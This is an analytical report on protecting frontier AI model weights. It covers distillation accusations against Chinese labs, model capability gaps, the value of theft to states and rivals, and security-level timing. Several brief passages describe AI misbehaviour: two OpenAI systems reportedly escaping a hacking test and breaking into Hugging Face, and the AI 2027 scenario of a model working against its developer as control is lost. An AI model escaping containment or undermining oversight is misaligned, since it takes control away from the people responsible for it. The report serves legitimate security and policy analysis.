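### The replies and the strength of the evidence

China rejected the accusations the next day. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, attributed the country's progress in AI to its own technological strength and urged the United States to avoid "unfounded accusations or smears" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to Chan's request for comment.

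*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. The ministry had said in July that many American companies distil Chinese models. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* agrees that the practice is common in legitimate research, and notes that American AI companies face lawsuits for training on other people's work. The complaint about double standards is fair but has little bearing on security, which depends on how much ability distillation transfers.

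Chen and Li, who write for the state-run Global Times, also object that the agencies provided no evidence. This is overstated, because the agencies name companies, periods, source models and tasks, and CyberScoop reports that they also list common tactics. But outsiders would need the American developers' usage records to check most of these claims. Anthropic and OpenAI, which hold such records, made similar accusations earlier in 2026. The agencies may have relied on the same records, and if so, their advisory adds less independent support than it seems to.

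Some details are wrong or at least careless. The agencies say that DeepSeek drew on American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, and they date R1 to early 2025. But their list of source models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after that period, in August and September 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but then the period is wrong. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI has published. These errors don't clear the companies, but they are a reason not to rely on any single entry.

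The agencies' boldest claim is that distillation is the core of the companies' development, not just a supplement. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The alleged quantities could supply most of the data for the last stages of training, when a model learns to reason through problems and use tools, though not for the rest of training. Developers use far less data in those last stages. DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1 describes a set of about 800,000 examples for this purpose, which comes to four billion tokens at 5,000 tokens each. The claim looks doubtful when compared with the total volume of training data, because DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and ten billion is less than a thousandth of that.

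### How much ability distillation transfers

Early experiments suggested that distillation mostly copies style. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained small open models on answers from ChatGPT. Human raters at first found the models' answers about as good as ChatGPT's, but more careful tests showed that the models had barely improved on tasks that the training examples didn't cover well. The researchers concluded that open developers would gain more from building better base models than from imitation.

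Distillation became more effective once models began to write out long chains of reasoning, because a student model can learn from the steps as well as the answer. DeepSeek tested this in its R1 paper by training a Qwen model with 32 billion weights in two ways. One method rewarded the model for good answers to practice problems, and the other trained it to imitate examples prepared with R1, a much larger model.

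| Test | Practice alone | Imitation of R1 | R1 itself | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% | 78% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 40.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% | 66% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% | 43% |

The last column shows the student's gain from imitation as a fraction of the gap between practice alone and the teacher. Imitation helped least in science, perhaps because science questions require broad knowledge and a small model can store less of it.

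A student model may not need many examples. In *s1* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained another Qwen model of the same size on 1,000 questions with reasoning from a Google model. Its score on the same mathematics test rose from 26.7% to 50%. The base model had evidently learned much of the necessary mathematics already, and the examples taught it to use that knowledge. A laboratory with strong models should therefore benefit more from distillation than one with weak models, and a developer that tries to stop distillation has to detect small amounts of copying.

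DeepSeek's figures probably overstate how much research uplift a rival could get through distillation. DeepSeek could see all of R1's reasoning, while developers such as OpenAI show customers only a summary. That protection sometimes fails. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports a flaw at OpenAI that could have made distillation cheaper. The tests behind DeepSeek's figures also consist of short problems with answers that a program can check. AI research includes week-long projects and decisions about which experiment to run, for which good training examples are longer, rarer and harder to recognise. However, the abilities that the Chinese companies allegedly sought, especially software engineering and tool use, are the ones that help most with routine AI research.

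A rival that only imitates will also tend to stay behind the model it copies. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Chinese companies "can never get ahead of us" for this reason, Chan reports. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not last as developers get better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Bessent's "never" is too strong, because a company can start from distilled abilities, improve on them through its own training, and put the money it saves into research. A rival can also erase most of the leader's lead without overtaking it.

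The agencies recommend that American companies watch for suspicious accounts, share what they find and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Altered answers would spoil the distillers' training data without alerting them, but would also mislead any honest customer who was wrongly suspected. Anthropic abandoned its hidden limit on Fable 5 because of much the same objection.

### Whether it makes sense to guard one route

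The obvious objection to uplift-based security requirements is that a developer could spend heavily on guarding its weights while rivals obtained much of the benefit in other ways. The record supports this objection. The largest alleged transfer of ability from American to Chinese laboratories took place through accounts that anyone could pay a reseller to use, and securing the weights would not have prevented it.

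Distillation gives a rival less than theft does, so the objection is not decisive. Distillation passes on only part of a model's ability, and only from models the rival can query. Developers keep some of their best research models, such as Anthropic's Model 2, to themselves, so rivals cannot distill them. If the agencies are right, Chinese developers have been distilling since 2024 and still trail by some months, a gap that stealing the weights could close at once.

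In the formula from the previous section, distillation narrows the thief's gap (g) and raises the research speed the thief would have without the theft (m0). If the stolen model makes research 1.7 times as fast, the thief could otherwise manage 1.4 times and the gap is nine months, the leader loses 9 + 0.3 × 12 = 12.6 baseline months over a year. If distillation improved until the gap was five months and m0 was 1.5, the loss would be only 5 + 0.2 × 12 = 7.4 months, and expensive protection for the weights would be harder to justify.

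Reducing distillation would have the opposite effect. If developers blocked enough of it to widen the gap to 12 months and lower m0 to 1.2, the loss from a theft would be 12 + 0.5 × 12 = 18 months, over 40% more than before. A developer that cracks down on distillation should therefore strengthen its weight security at the same time.

These figures are lower than some warnings suggest. Gekker and colleagues write that adversaries who steal weights could erase "potentially years" of technological advantage. With today's gap and estimates of uplift, the loss is closer to one year. It would reach several years only if the stolen model made research at least three times as fast. The developer might well not have released a model that good, in which case theft would again be the main way for a rival to get it.

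Some measures that protect weights also protect the methods used to build models. Background checks, logs and separate approval for sensitive actions can catch an employee who copies design documents as well as one who copies a model. But a cap on outgoing data works only because weights are very large. A thousand pages of documents would pass through it in seconds. A developer that meets its security target mainly with measures like the cap will leave its methods about as exposed as before.

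## What rivals, states and open-weight developers would gain

The value of a stolen model depends on who receives it. American rivals have plenty of chips but are barely behind the leader. Chinese companies are further behind and short of chips, though their government could pool the country's chips. After a public leak, most people who downloaded the model would be unable to run it.

### How far behind the followers are

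Estimates of the gap between the best Chinese and American models in 2026 run from a few weeks to nine months, and much of the spread comes from how people measure the gap. Epoch AI has the longest record, based on its capabilities index. On that index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14.

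CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reached a similar answer by another method. In April it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind. CAISI treats models like students sitting an exam. Each model has an ability score θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI finds the scores that best fit all the results, then checks when American models reached the same level. On its published scale, an extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving.

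The tests DeepSeek chose to report implied a gap of only two months. CAISI is part of a government that wants American models to lead, but it committed to its list of tests in advance and included some that weren't public. DeepSeek's model nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics, but scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on a private programming test and 32% to its 71% on hacking. AI research depends more on programming than on competition mathematics, so CAISI's eight-month figure is probably the better guide to research uplift.

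Moonshot's Kimi K3 renewed debate in July about how far China trails the United States in AI. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that it trailed only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in rankings by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up, and Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, reported analysts' view that the gap could shrink to "weeks". However, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, tested whether models could turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks. Kimi K3 never gained full control of a target, while the leading American models did so in 20 cases on average.

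The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 prefers to compare trend lines rather than single models in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. This keeps one strong release from swinging the estimate, but it could also hide a real jump. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, beat even OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index in October. A month later, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

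The gap between open and closed models is similar to the gap between Chinese and American models, since most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI put it at four months for the first part of 2026. In hacking, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. By October the best open model was six to seven months behind in hacking, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

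| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and American models, general index | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier, five fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models, general index | 4 months |
| Shen, July 2026 | Kimi K3 and the American frontier, analysts' judgement | Possibly weeks |
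| AISI, July 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Ahmed, November 2026 | Chinese models and their competitors | Up to 9 months |

Seven months seems a fair central estimate of China's lag, but the frontier now moves faster than it would without AI help. At the AI Futures Project's estimate of 1.7 times the historical pace, seven calendar months equal about 12 baseline months, so the nine used in the earlier examples may be slightly low. The estimates also mostly compare released models, and a thief might take an unreleased one.

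### A rival company

An American rival would gain the least. In July the two best models came from different companies and had appeared less than three weeks apart. Such a rival already has a model almost as useful for research as the one it could steal, and it would risk prosecution for a few weeks' advantage. It would probably learn more from the leader's training methods than from its weights.

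A Chinese company would gain more. In May, open models trailed closed ones by four months, or eight points on Epoch's index. At the earlier figure of 9% more research productivity per point, a laboratory that switched from the best open model to the best closed one would double its researchers' productivity (1.09^8 ≈ 2). Under the same equal-weights assumptions as before, that would speed up its overall progress by about 21%.

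A rival's supply of chips would limit how much it gained from a stolen model. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity. A company in that position would have to divide its chips among paying customers, experiments and copies of the stolen model.

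The stolen model might ease the shortage a little by writing better kernels, the small programs that carry out a chip's basic calculations. Better kernels let a laboratory run more experiments on the same hardware. Export controls push Chinese developers towards Huawei's Ascend chips, which need their own kernels. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in the newsletter Import AI that Chinese researchers built AscendGYM, a benchmark for kernels that AI systems write for these chips. Calculations that assume fixed computing power may therefore underestimate the value of research uplift to a thief short of good chips.

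### A state with large computing resources

A state can pool chips from several companies, give the stolen model to all of them and keep the theft secret. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the large AI clusters they could identify, and China about 15%. If five American companies had equal shares of the American total, each would have as much as all of China. A Chinese national project could then roughly match one leading American company, even if no single Chinese company could. The data are from early 2025 and cover a minority of the world's AI chips, so this comparison is rough.

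Intelligence agencies would also have uses for the model outside AI research. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that a state with enough chips could search a chosen target's software for flaws on demand, instead of having to collect them in advance, as it does now. In British tests, letting a model use 100 million tokens instead of 10 million improved its results on simulated attacks by up to 59%. A state might well steal a model for this purpose alone, and its AI laboratories would then get the research uplift too.

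### Open-weight developers after a leak

A public leak would spread a model widely, but few people could use the full version because of its size. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion weights. Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes, about ten times the memory of an Nvidia H200 data-centre chip. Hobbyists cannot run a model that large at home. Cloud companies could, but many would presumably refuse to host a stolen file.

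A leak would lead to smaller versions of the model. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer chips match frontier performance within a year or less, and developers could shorten that lag by distilling the leaked model. They could also improve the leaked model itself. Bengio and colleagues note that gains in AI ability come increasingly from techniques applied after a model's initial training, which outsiders with a copy of the model can use.

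AI systems already do some AI research, though they need a lot of chips to do it well. *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026) reports that Locus, a research system from the start-up Intology, scored 44.7% on a benchmark for improving open-weight models and beat the human baseline when it had far more computing power. A leaked research model would therefore help well-equipped open-weight developers much more than everyone else.

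When model weights leak publicly, the leader loses ground to everyone, but no single rival gets the private advantage that a secret theft would give it. Later thefts are also worth less because everyone already has a good research assistant.

### Which harms need research uplift

A stolen model loses its safeguards whether or not it is good at AI research. But users of free models already face few limits. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the government tests. A theft therefore adds only the dangerous abilities that free models still lack, such as taking full control of a browser in the July tests.

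The thief also immediately gains any dangerous abilities the stolen model already has, without doing any research. Uplift matters for abilities that nobody has yet. Suppose one such ability is 12 baseline months beyond the leader's current model, and the thief is nine baseline months behind the leader. Without the theft, the thief has 21 baseline months of progress to make and works at 1.4 times the baseline speed with its existing AI help.

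| Case | Thief's research speed | Months until the new ability | Months saved by catching up | Months saved by extra uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | 1.4 | 15.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Theft of a model that adds no uplift | 1.4 | 8.6 | 6.4 | 0 |
| Theft with current estimates of uplift | 1.7 | 7.1 | 6.4 | 1.5 |
| Theft of a model that triples research speed | 3 | 4.0 | 6.4 | 4.6 |

For abilities just beyond the leader's model, catching up saves more time than faster research does, even when the model triples research speed. Uplift matters more for abilities further away. For an ability 36 baseline months beyond the leader's model, catching up still saves 6.4 months, but tripled research speed saves another 13.7.

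Any theft that closes the gap also leaves the leader less time for safety work. Uplift makes this worse because the thief gains more ground whenever the leader slows down. If the leader stops for three months to examine a worrying model, a follower at baseline speed makes three months of progress, while a thief working at triple speed makes nine baseline months of progress, enough to use up the entire lead assumed in these examples.

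Society's time to adapt depends on how soon a dangerous ability reaches people who will misuse it. A few months can matter, because defences spread slowly. IAPS cites data showing that the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and a confirmed attack using it fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 20 hours in April 2026. In a survey of organisations that run industrial equipment, only 15% installed fixes at least once a month. An early public leak would expose these organisations sooner, with or without research uplift. A state that kept its copy secret and used it sparingly would do less of this harm.

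The argument about the balance of power depends most on uplift. Situational Awareness, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues that whoever leads on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) will have a decisive military advantage. A stolen coding assistant would not give a state anything close to that advantage, but a stolen model that automates AI research might, if the state had the chips to use it, because the state could then build superintelligence itself.

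### The case for guarding a lead

The scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), from the AI Futures Project, puts these steps into a story. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses its Agent-1 model to make algorithmic progress 50% faster. Its Chinese rival is about six months behind, and the forecasters suppose that stealing Agent-1 would raise China's research speed by nearly 50%. In early 2027 Chinese spies steal the next model, Agent-2, which triples the pace of algorithmic progress. Later that year OpenBrain finds signs that a newer model is working against it. A committee must decide whether to stop using the model, and those who want to keep using it argue that China is only two months behind.

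In one ending the company races on and humanity loses control, while in the other the company slows down and humanity survives. The theft weakens the argument for slowing down when slowing down is most valuable. The speed-ups and dates are assumptions for which the scenario gives no independent evidence, but it shows that one theft can matter long after the stolen model is out of date.

Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, applies the same reasoning to today's companies. The labs justify racing by saying they must stay ahead of China, but the theft of an automated researcher would erase their lead and leave them no extra time to work on safety. Harjas concludes that America should not let the labs push the frontier until they are secure against attacks by states.

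Part of the evidence is Hacktron's break-in at OpenAI, which is not known to have reached any weights. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) goes further and calls every leading American laboratory "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has agents or access inside. That may be true, but no public evidence comes close to proving it.

Stopping also shortens the lead that Harjas wants to protect. Suppose a three-month delay would reliably prevent a theft that closes a seven-month gap. When the thief's only gain is catching up, the delay preserves more of the lead than it uses up only if the theft was otherwise more than 3/7, or 43%, likely. Research uplift lowers that threshold, because a thief whose research also speeds up reduces the lead by more than seven months. Harjas's argument is therefore much stronger for a model that automates research than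 for one that merely assists it.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang make a different case for protecting weights in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They want governments to keep the weights of dangerous models away from terrorists and other rogue groups, much as they guard materials for nuclear weapons. Their argument supports securing weights against criminals and public leaks even if a superpower could still steal them.

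*Superintelligence Strategy* relies on deterrence between great powers. It predicts that any state that tries to dominate the world through superintelligence will provoke sabotage, from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, and it treats fully automated AI research as the most alarming sign of such an attempt. On this view a large lead is dangerous, because it gives rivals a reason to attack. Secure weights would still prevent escalation that starts with a theft, as in *AI 2027*, where China steals model weights and the United States responds with cyberattacks on the Chinese project.

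### The case against, and the replies

Critics of tight control doubt that a protected lead would make people safer. The Stimson Center essay, which argues for putting defence first, notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency. It also warns that officials can use safety restrictions to punish companies they dislike. Countries that rely on American models could lose access to them overnight, as the June export order showed, and may turn to Chinese ones.

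Restrictions have already hurt defenders. *China has subverted the AI race* (Cain, 2026) describes how two OpenAI systems escaped from a hacking test in July and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face's security team tried to use leading American models to investigate, but the models refused, so the team downloaded and used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. IAPS found a similar problem in the early access Anthropic gave to Mythos. Anthropic offered $100 million in usage credits, mostly to large technology firms and other selected organisations, but donated $4 million to groups that secure open-source software, which those firms also depend on.

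Supporters of weight security can answer that filters and access lists caused these problems, and that a developer can protect its weights from theft without preventing anyone from using the model. It could, for example, still give Hugging Face an unfiltered account. But the developer or its government could revoke that account, so a hospital or small country that wants a tool nobody can withdraw needs its own copy. An open model a few months behind the best is often good enough, as it was for Hugging Face, so the loss from keeping the best weights secret is real but modest.

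The objection that security concentrates power is stronger when the model can automate research. The model's owner could use it to build better models that nobody else has, and good security would keep outsiders from obtaining them or examining them independently. This problem remains even in the happier ending of *AI 2027*, where a small committee controls the most powerful AI.

Theft is a poor remedy for concentrated power. If a state steals weights in secret, one more small group gains great power without any benefit to the public. A leak spreads access more widely, but criminals get it too, and the groups with the most chips benefit most. Two powerful rivals may at least restrain each other, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that each side's ability to sabotage the other would provide the same restraint, which doesn't require a stolen model.

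Nothing obliges a company to use its lead for safety, and it may use the extra months to race further ahead. OpenAI did slow down over Astra, but it paused only one kind of training, for two weeks. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety measures affect America's lead so little that it is unclear whether they shrink or extend it. If so, developers can do ordinary safety work without a protected lead, which weakens the case for protecting one. The lead matters only if a developer might need to stop for months, as in *AI 2027*, and then the benefit depends on someone having both the will and the authority to stop it. Better security reduces how much of its lead a developer would lose in a long pause, but it doesn't give anyone the will or the authority to impose one.

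Some critics would rather end the race by agreement. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that President Trump said in November that he and President Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, and that the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal had just warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Chinese laboratory leaders are also talking openly about AI that improves itself, so interest in restraint coexists with interest in going faster. The strategies Clark describes for the United States include a verified global halt above set thresholds and joint development with China.

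Secure weights would help with either a halt or a joint project. Each side would find it hard to trust a halt if the other might have stolen an automated researcher and be using it in secret. Partners in a joint project would want to know that none of them was copying the weights for its own use. But security measures that prevent theft can also block inspectors, so a government that wants an agreement would need to arrange for inspection while it puts those measures in place.

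## Whether the required security stops the likely thief in time

Securing weights preserves a lead only if the security can stop the likely thieves and is ready before they try. Google recommends SL3 for a model that has sped up research. A company could probably have SL3 ready in time, but RAND did not design it to stop states. SL4 would protect better against the likely thief, but a company that starts work on it only when today's triggers are met will probably finish too late.

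### The likely thief and the level that would stop it

Google recommends only SL2+ for models that help with weapons, because the people who would benefit most probably couldn't break into a well-guarded company. Anthropic reasons similarly. For a model that helps people with basic technical training make known weapons, it asks the industry for precautions against opportunistic theft. For a model that could replace scarce experts in designing new weapons, it has in mind a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates, and recommends security close to SL4.

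Research uplift mainly helps organisations with chips and skilled staff, including states that can pool their companies' chips. If Google applied its reasoning about weapons to research uplift, it would recommend at least SL4.

| Possible thief | Gain from research uplift | RAND category | SL3 | SL4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists and activists | Very little, but they might publish the weights | OC1 or OC2 | Should stop them | Should stop them |
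| Criminal groups | Little, but they could sell or publish the weights | OC3 | Likely to stop them | Should stop them |
| An employee acting alone | Depends on the buyer | OC3 | Likely to stop them | Should stop them |
| A rival company without state help | Large if it trails by months and has chips | Roughly OC3 | Likely to stop it | Should stop it |
| A state, in a standard operation | Large if it can pool chips | OC4 | Not designed for this | Likely to stop most attempts |
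| A state, in a top-priority operation | Large if it can pool chips | OC5 | Not designed for this | Not designed for this |

A state can also keep trying. Suppose a company at SL3 would defeat any one standard operation 95% of the time, which is a generous assumption because SL3 is designed with criminals in mind. A state that made 20 attempts, far fewer than RAND thinks a leading state could make in a year, would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95^20). If a company at SL4 defeated 99% of attempts, the chance would be 18%. These figures treat attempts as independent, which real ones are not, since a company that catches one intruder will look for others. Even so, a defence against states clearly has to do much better than stopping most attempts.

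### Reasons for stopping at SL3

Google's main reason for stopping at SL3 is that the speed-up in AI research depends on workflows as well as weights. This reason is least convincing for the thief that matters most, a state that passes the stolen model to its leading AI companies, because the state can use those companies' tools and engineers as well.

A better reason is that modest uplift adds little to the harm of a theft. In the earlier example, it accounted for only about a sixteenth of the lead lost to a thief who already had similar help. That is a good argument against using research uplift to justify higher security at that stage. But the thief still gains nine months by catching up, so SL3 may not be enough for the model as a whole.

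Google also argues that its recommendations will do little good unless the whole field adopts them. If one of July's two leading companies had moved to SL4 and the other had stayed at SL3, a state could have stolen the second company's model instead. Anthropic similarly promises to keep to its industry-wide recommendations only in scenarios where it is confident that other relevant developers are doing so too, but if every company waits for that confidence, none will act first. Google's argument is weaker for a developer with a clear lead, or with an unreleased model that no rival can match, because a thief can't get an equivalent model elsewhere.

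### The case for SL4

Anthropic's current policy recommends security close to SL4 once AI has doubled the pace of progress, even if no model can yet replace its researchers. It also recommends that developers plan for the strongest plausible thief outside a credible industry-wide safety regime. Members of such a regime would not have to plan for theft by one another, so a working agreement between the United States and China could lower the level of security that each side's companies need.

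Anthropic's stated aim is that theft should not make even a team backed by a top-tier state much more likely to cause a catastrophe. Even SL4 falls short of this. A state might mount a top-priority operation to steal a model that automates AI research. Protecting such a model from that thief therefore requires SL5, which no working research laboratory can reach yet.

### What SL3 still achieves

SL3 would prevent many thefts that could do serious harm. A criminal group that stole a model could sell it to a state or publish it, and a public leak would give everyone the model's hacking and weapons abilities without its safeguards. SL3 also makes theft harder for states, which might otherwise get the weights by bribing an employee or exploiting a known software flaw. It reduces accidental leaks too, by limiting how many copies exist and how many people have access.

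The protection an SL3-like standard gives depends on which insiders it covers. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, the nearest equivalent, covers state programmes that attack many targets with known techniques. But it leaves out "sophisticated" insiders, meaning those who have lasting access to the systems that process weights or can request temporary access. These people could copy the weights most easily, so a foreign intelligence service would most want to recruit them.

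AI may also make attackers more capable than RAND assumed in 2024. AI agents could let the ten professionals in an OC3 operation do work that once took a hundred. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the Anthropic document of the same name, reports that Anthropic expects models to improve faster than defences do. If so, a company that keeps the same controls will be able to stop fewer attackers each year.

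### How long Anthropic took to recognise a doubled pace

Google can't recognise that a model "has been used" to speed up AI progress until it has been in use for some time. Anthropic's experience in 2026 gives some idea of how long that can take.

In February Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low" and judged Claude Opus 4.6 far from able to fully automate such work. METR objected in May that the argument did not account for a substantial speed-up before full automation. Such a speed-up matters for theft because a thief can benefit from faster research even if people still direct it. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no", and it asked for evidence that would give earlier notice of progress. METR still agreed in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the risk was very low, but it relied partly on later evidence,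 including its own tests of the model.

Anthropic's second report, in August, covered models up to 15 July. The company called the risk low, but with less confidence than before. It saw signs of acceleration but thought the pace had not yet doubled. According to Axios, it conceded that its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", so a better model could score about the same as its predecessor.

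Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes a newer test, CoBench, in which a model must find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. The test excludes problems that Mythos Preview handles reliably. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and the unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would indicate a model that could fully substitute for its research staff. Mythos 5 scored lower than Mythos Preview despite being newer, so differences of a few points probably mean little.

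METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for a doubled pace. Cotra concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had crossed it.

Anthropic changed its position within days, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). Its draft prospectus for investors had warned that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold, and an amendment on 10 November announced that it had. Anthropic based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The day before the amendment, its system card for Mythos 5.2 had judged, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can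 be true, since the system card concerns a single model and the amendment concerns where the company's research is heading.

In the system card for the previous version, Anthropic had judged that model to be well below its human researchers and engineers. Research can evidently nearly double in pace while models are still far from replacing people, as METR had warned in May.

If METR is right about the July models, Anthropic recognised the threshold almost four months late. METR dates the start of the faster pace to October 2025, more than a year before the announcement. Some delay is hard to avoid when the trigger depends on a trend. After three months at double speed, a developer is only three months ahead of its old trend. Anthropic's Mythos models jumped several months ahead of trend in one step, and the company did not think AI assistance had caused the jump. An assessor needs many months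 of results to tell a lasting change of pace from one unusually good model.

Google's wording could delay recognition further. Anthropic's policy counts a doubling that the company observes or expects, and the word "expect" allowed the November decision. Under a rule based on what a model "has been used" to do, Anthropic could have waited for clearer evidence.

### How long the protections take to build

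RAND judged in its 2024 study that companies could carry out most of its urgent recommendations within about a year if they made them a priority. Those include keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer people access, both central to SL3. Anthropic took 20 months to put ASL-3 in place. It set out the standard in its first policy in September 2023 and, according to its post on version 3 of the policy, activated the safeguards in May 2025. That work also included filters against biological misuse, and no model had required the standard in the meantime, so a company in a hurry could probably be quicker.

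The time needed to reach SL4 is less clear. The SL5 Task Force's timetable implies that SL5 will take roughly three to five years from the group's founding in 2025. SL4 should take less time than SL5 and more than SL3, so two years is a reasonable guess for a company that starts with good ordinary security.

Models change a great deal in that time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the length of tasks, mostly in software, that models can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every 3.6 months. Length here means the time a skilled person would need. At that rate, it grows tenfold in one year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10) and a hundredfold in two. Public models can now handle tasks of up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. If a company needed 20 months to secure today's models, it should have started when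 the models of the time could handle only one-hour tasks.

Late recognition therefore matters less for SL3 than for SL4. Google already recommends SL2+ for several other dangerous abilities, and a company that has put those measures in place has done much of the work for SL3, but SL4 is a bigger step. The AI Futures Project expects automated researchers in 2027. If SL4 takes two years to build, a company that wanted it ready for them by mid-2027 should have started in mid-2025. A company that started in November 2026, when Anthropic announced its threshold, would finish in late 2028.

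### Alerts and earlier triggers

Google sets its alert thresholds slightly below the main ones to flag a model that might reach the main threshold before the next full assessment. The warning therefore only has to cover the time between assessments, which could be much shorter than the time needed to build SL4 security. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or move the alert threshold. If a model sets off the alert but still seems far from the main threshold, Google may raise the alert threshold.

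Google also times its assessments more by release than by the risk of theft. It promises a full assessment before a new model's first external release, except for some low-risk trials, and tests versions during development as it considers appropriate. But a thief can take a model as soon as its weights exist. If Google kept a model for its own research, as Anthropic has kept Model 2, there would be no external release to set a firm deadline for the full assessment.

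Version 3.1 of Google's framework added a lower tier for models that are good enough at stealth and at understanding their own situation that Google can't rule out that they will undermine human control. Google requires adequate security at this tier but doesn't recommend a particular level. The tier also gives no early warning of research uplift, because a model could greatly help researchers without being good at evading oversight.

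A company could solve much of the timing problem by setting one threshold for starting work on the protections and a higher one for finishing them. It would start early enough to finish before it expects to reach the higher threshold, with a margin for error. That forecast can be badly wrong, but if the company waits for certainty, its newest model will be exposed while it builds the protections.

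Anthropic has already built security before it was needed. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began the work when its latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require ASL-3, because it expected that a model in the near future might. The protections were ready when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's current policy also concedes that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds, with less demanding protections, may be sensible for AI research.

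Anthropic now treats the doubling as a possible early warning. In August it said the danger that mattered most for its decisions was runaway progress, in which effective compute grows between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold in a year. The policy's example of normal progress is ninefold growth a year. At that rate, those increases would take about three years and ten and a half years, close to the three-year and ten-year cases in the earlier estimates of what full automation could do. In both cases, a stolen model's speed-up gain exceeds its catch-up gain. A doubling is therefore a sensible point to begin work on SL4, provided that the runaway phase is at least two years away.

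CoBench suggests that the required security may not be ready in time. Model 2 scored eight points more than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was using about three months earlier. At that rate, a model would reach 85% in spring 2027, roughly eight months after July. Three scores are far too few for a good forecast, and the last few points may be the hardest to gain. But even if progress on CoBench were half as fast, a model would reach 85% before a company could finish a two-year security project begun in July.

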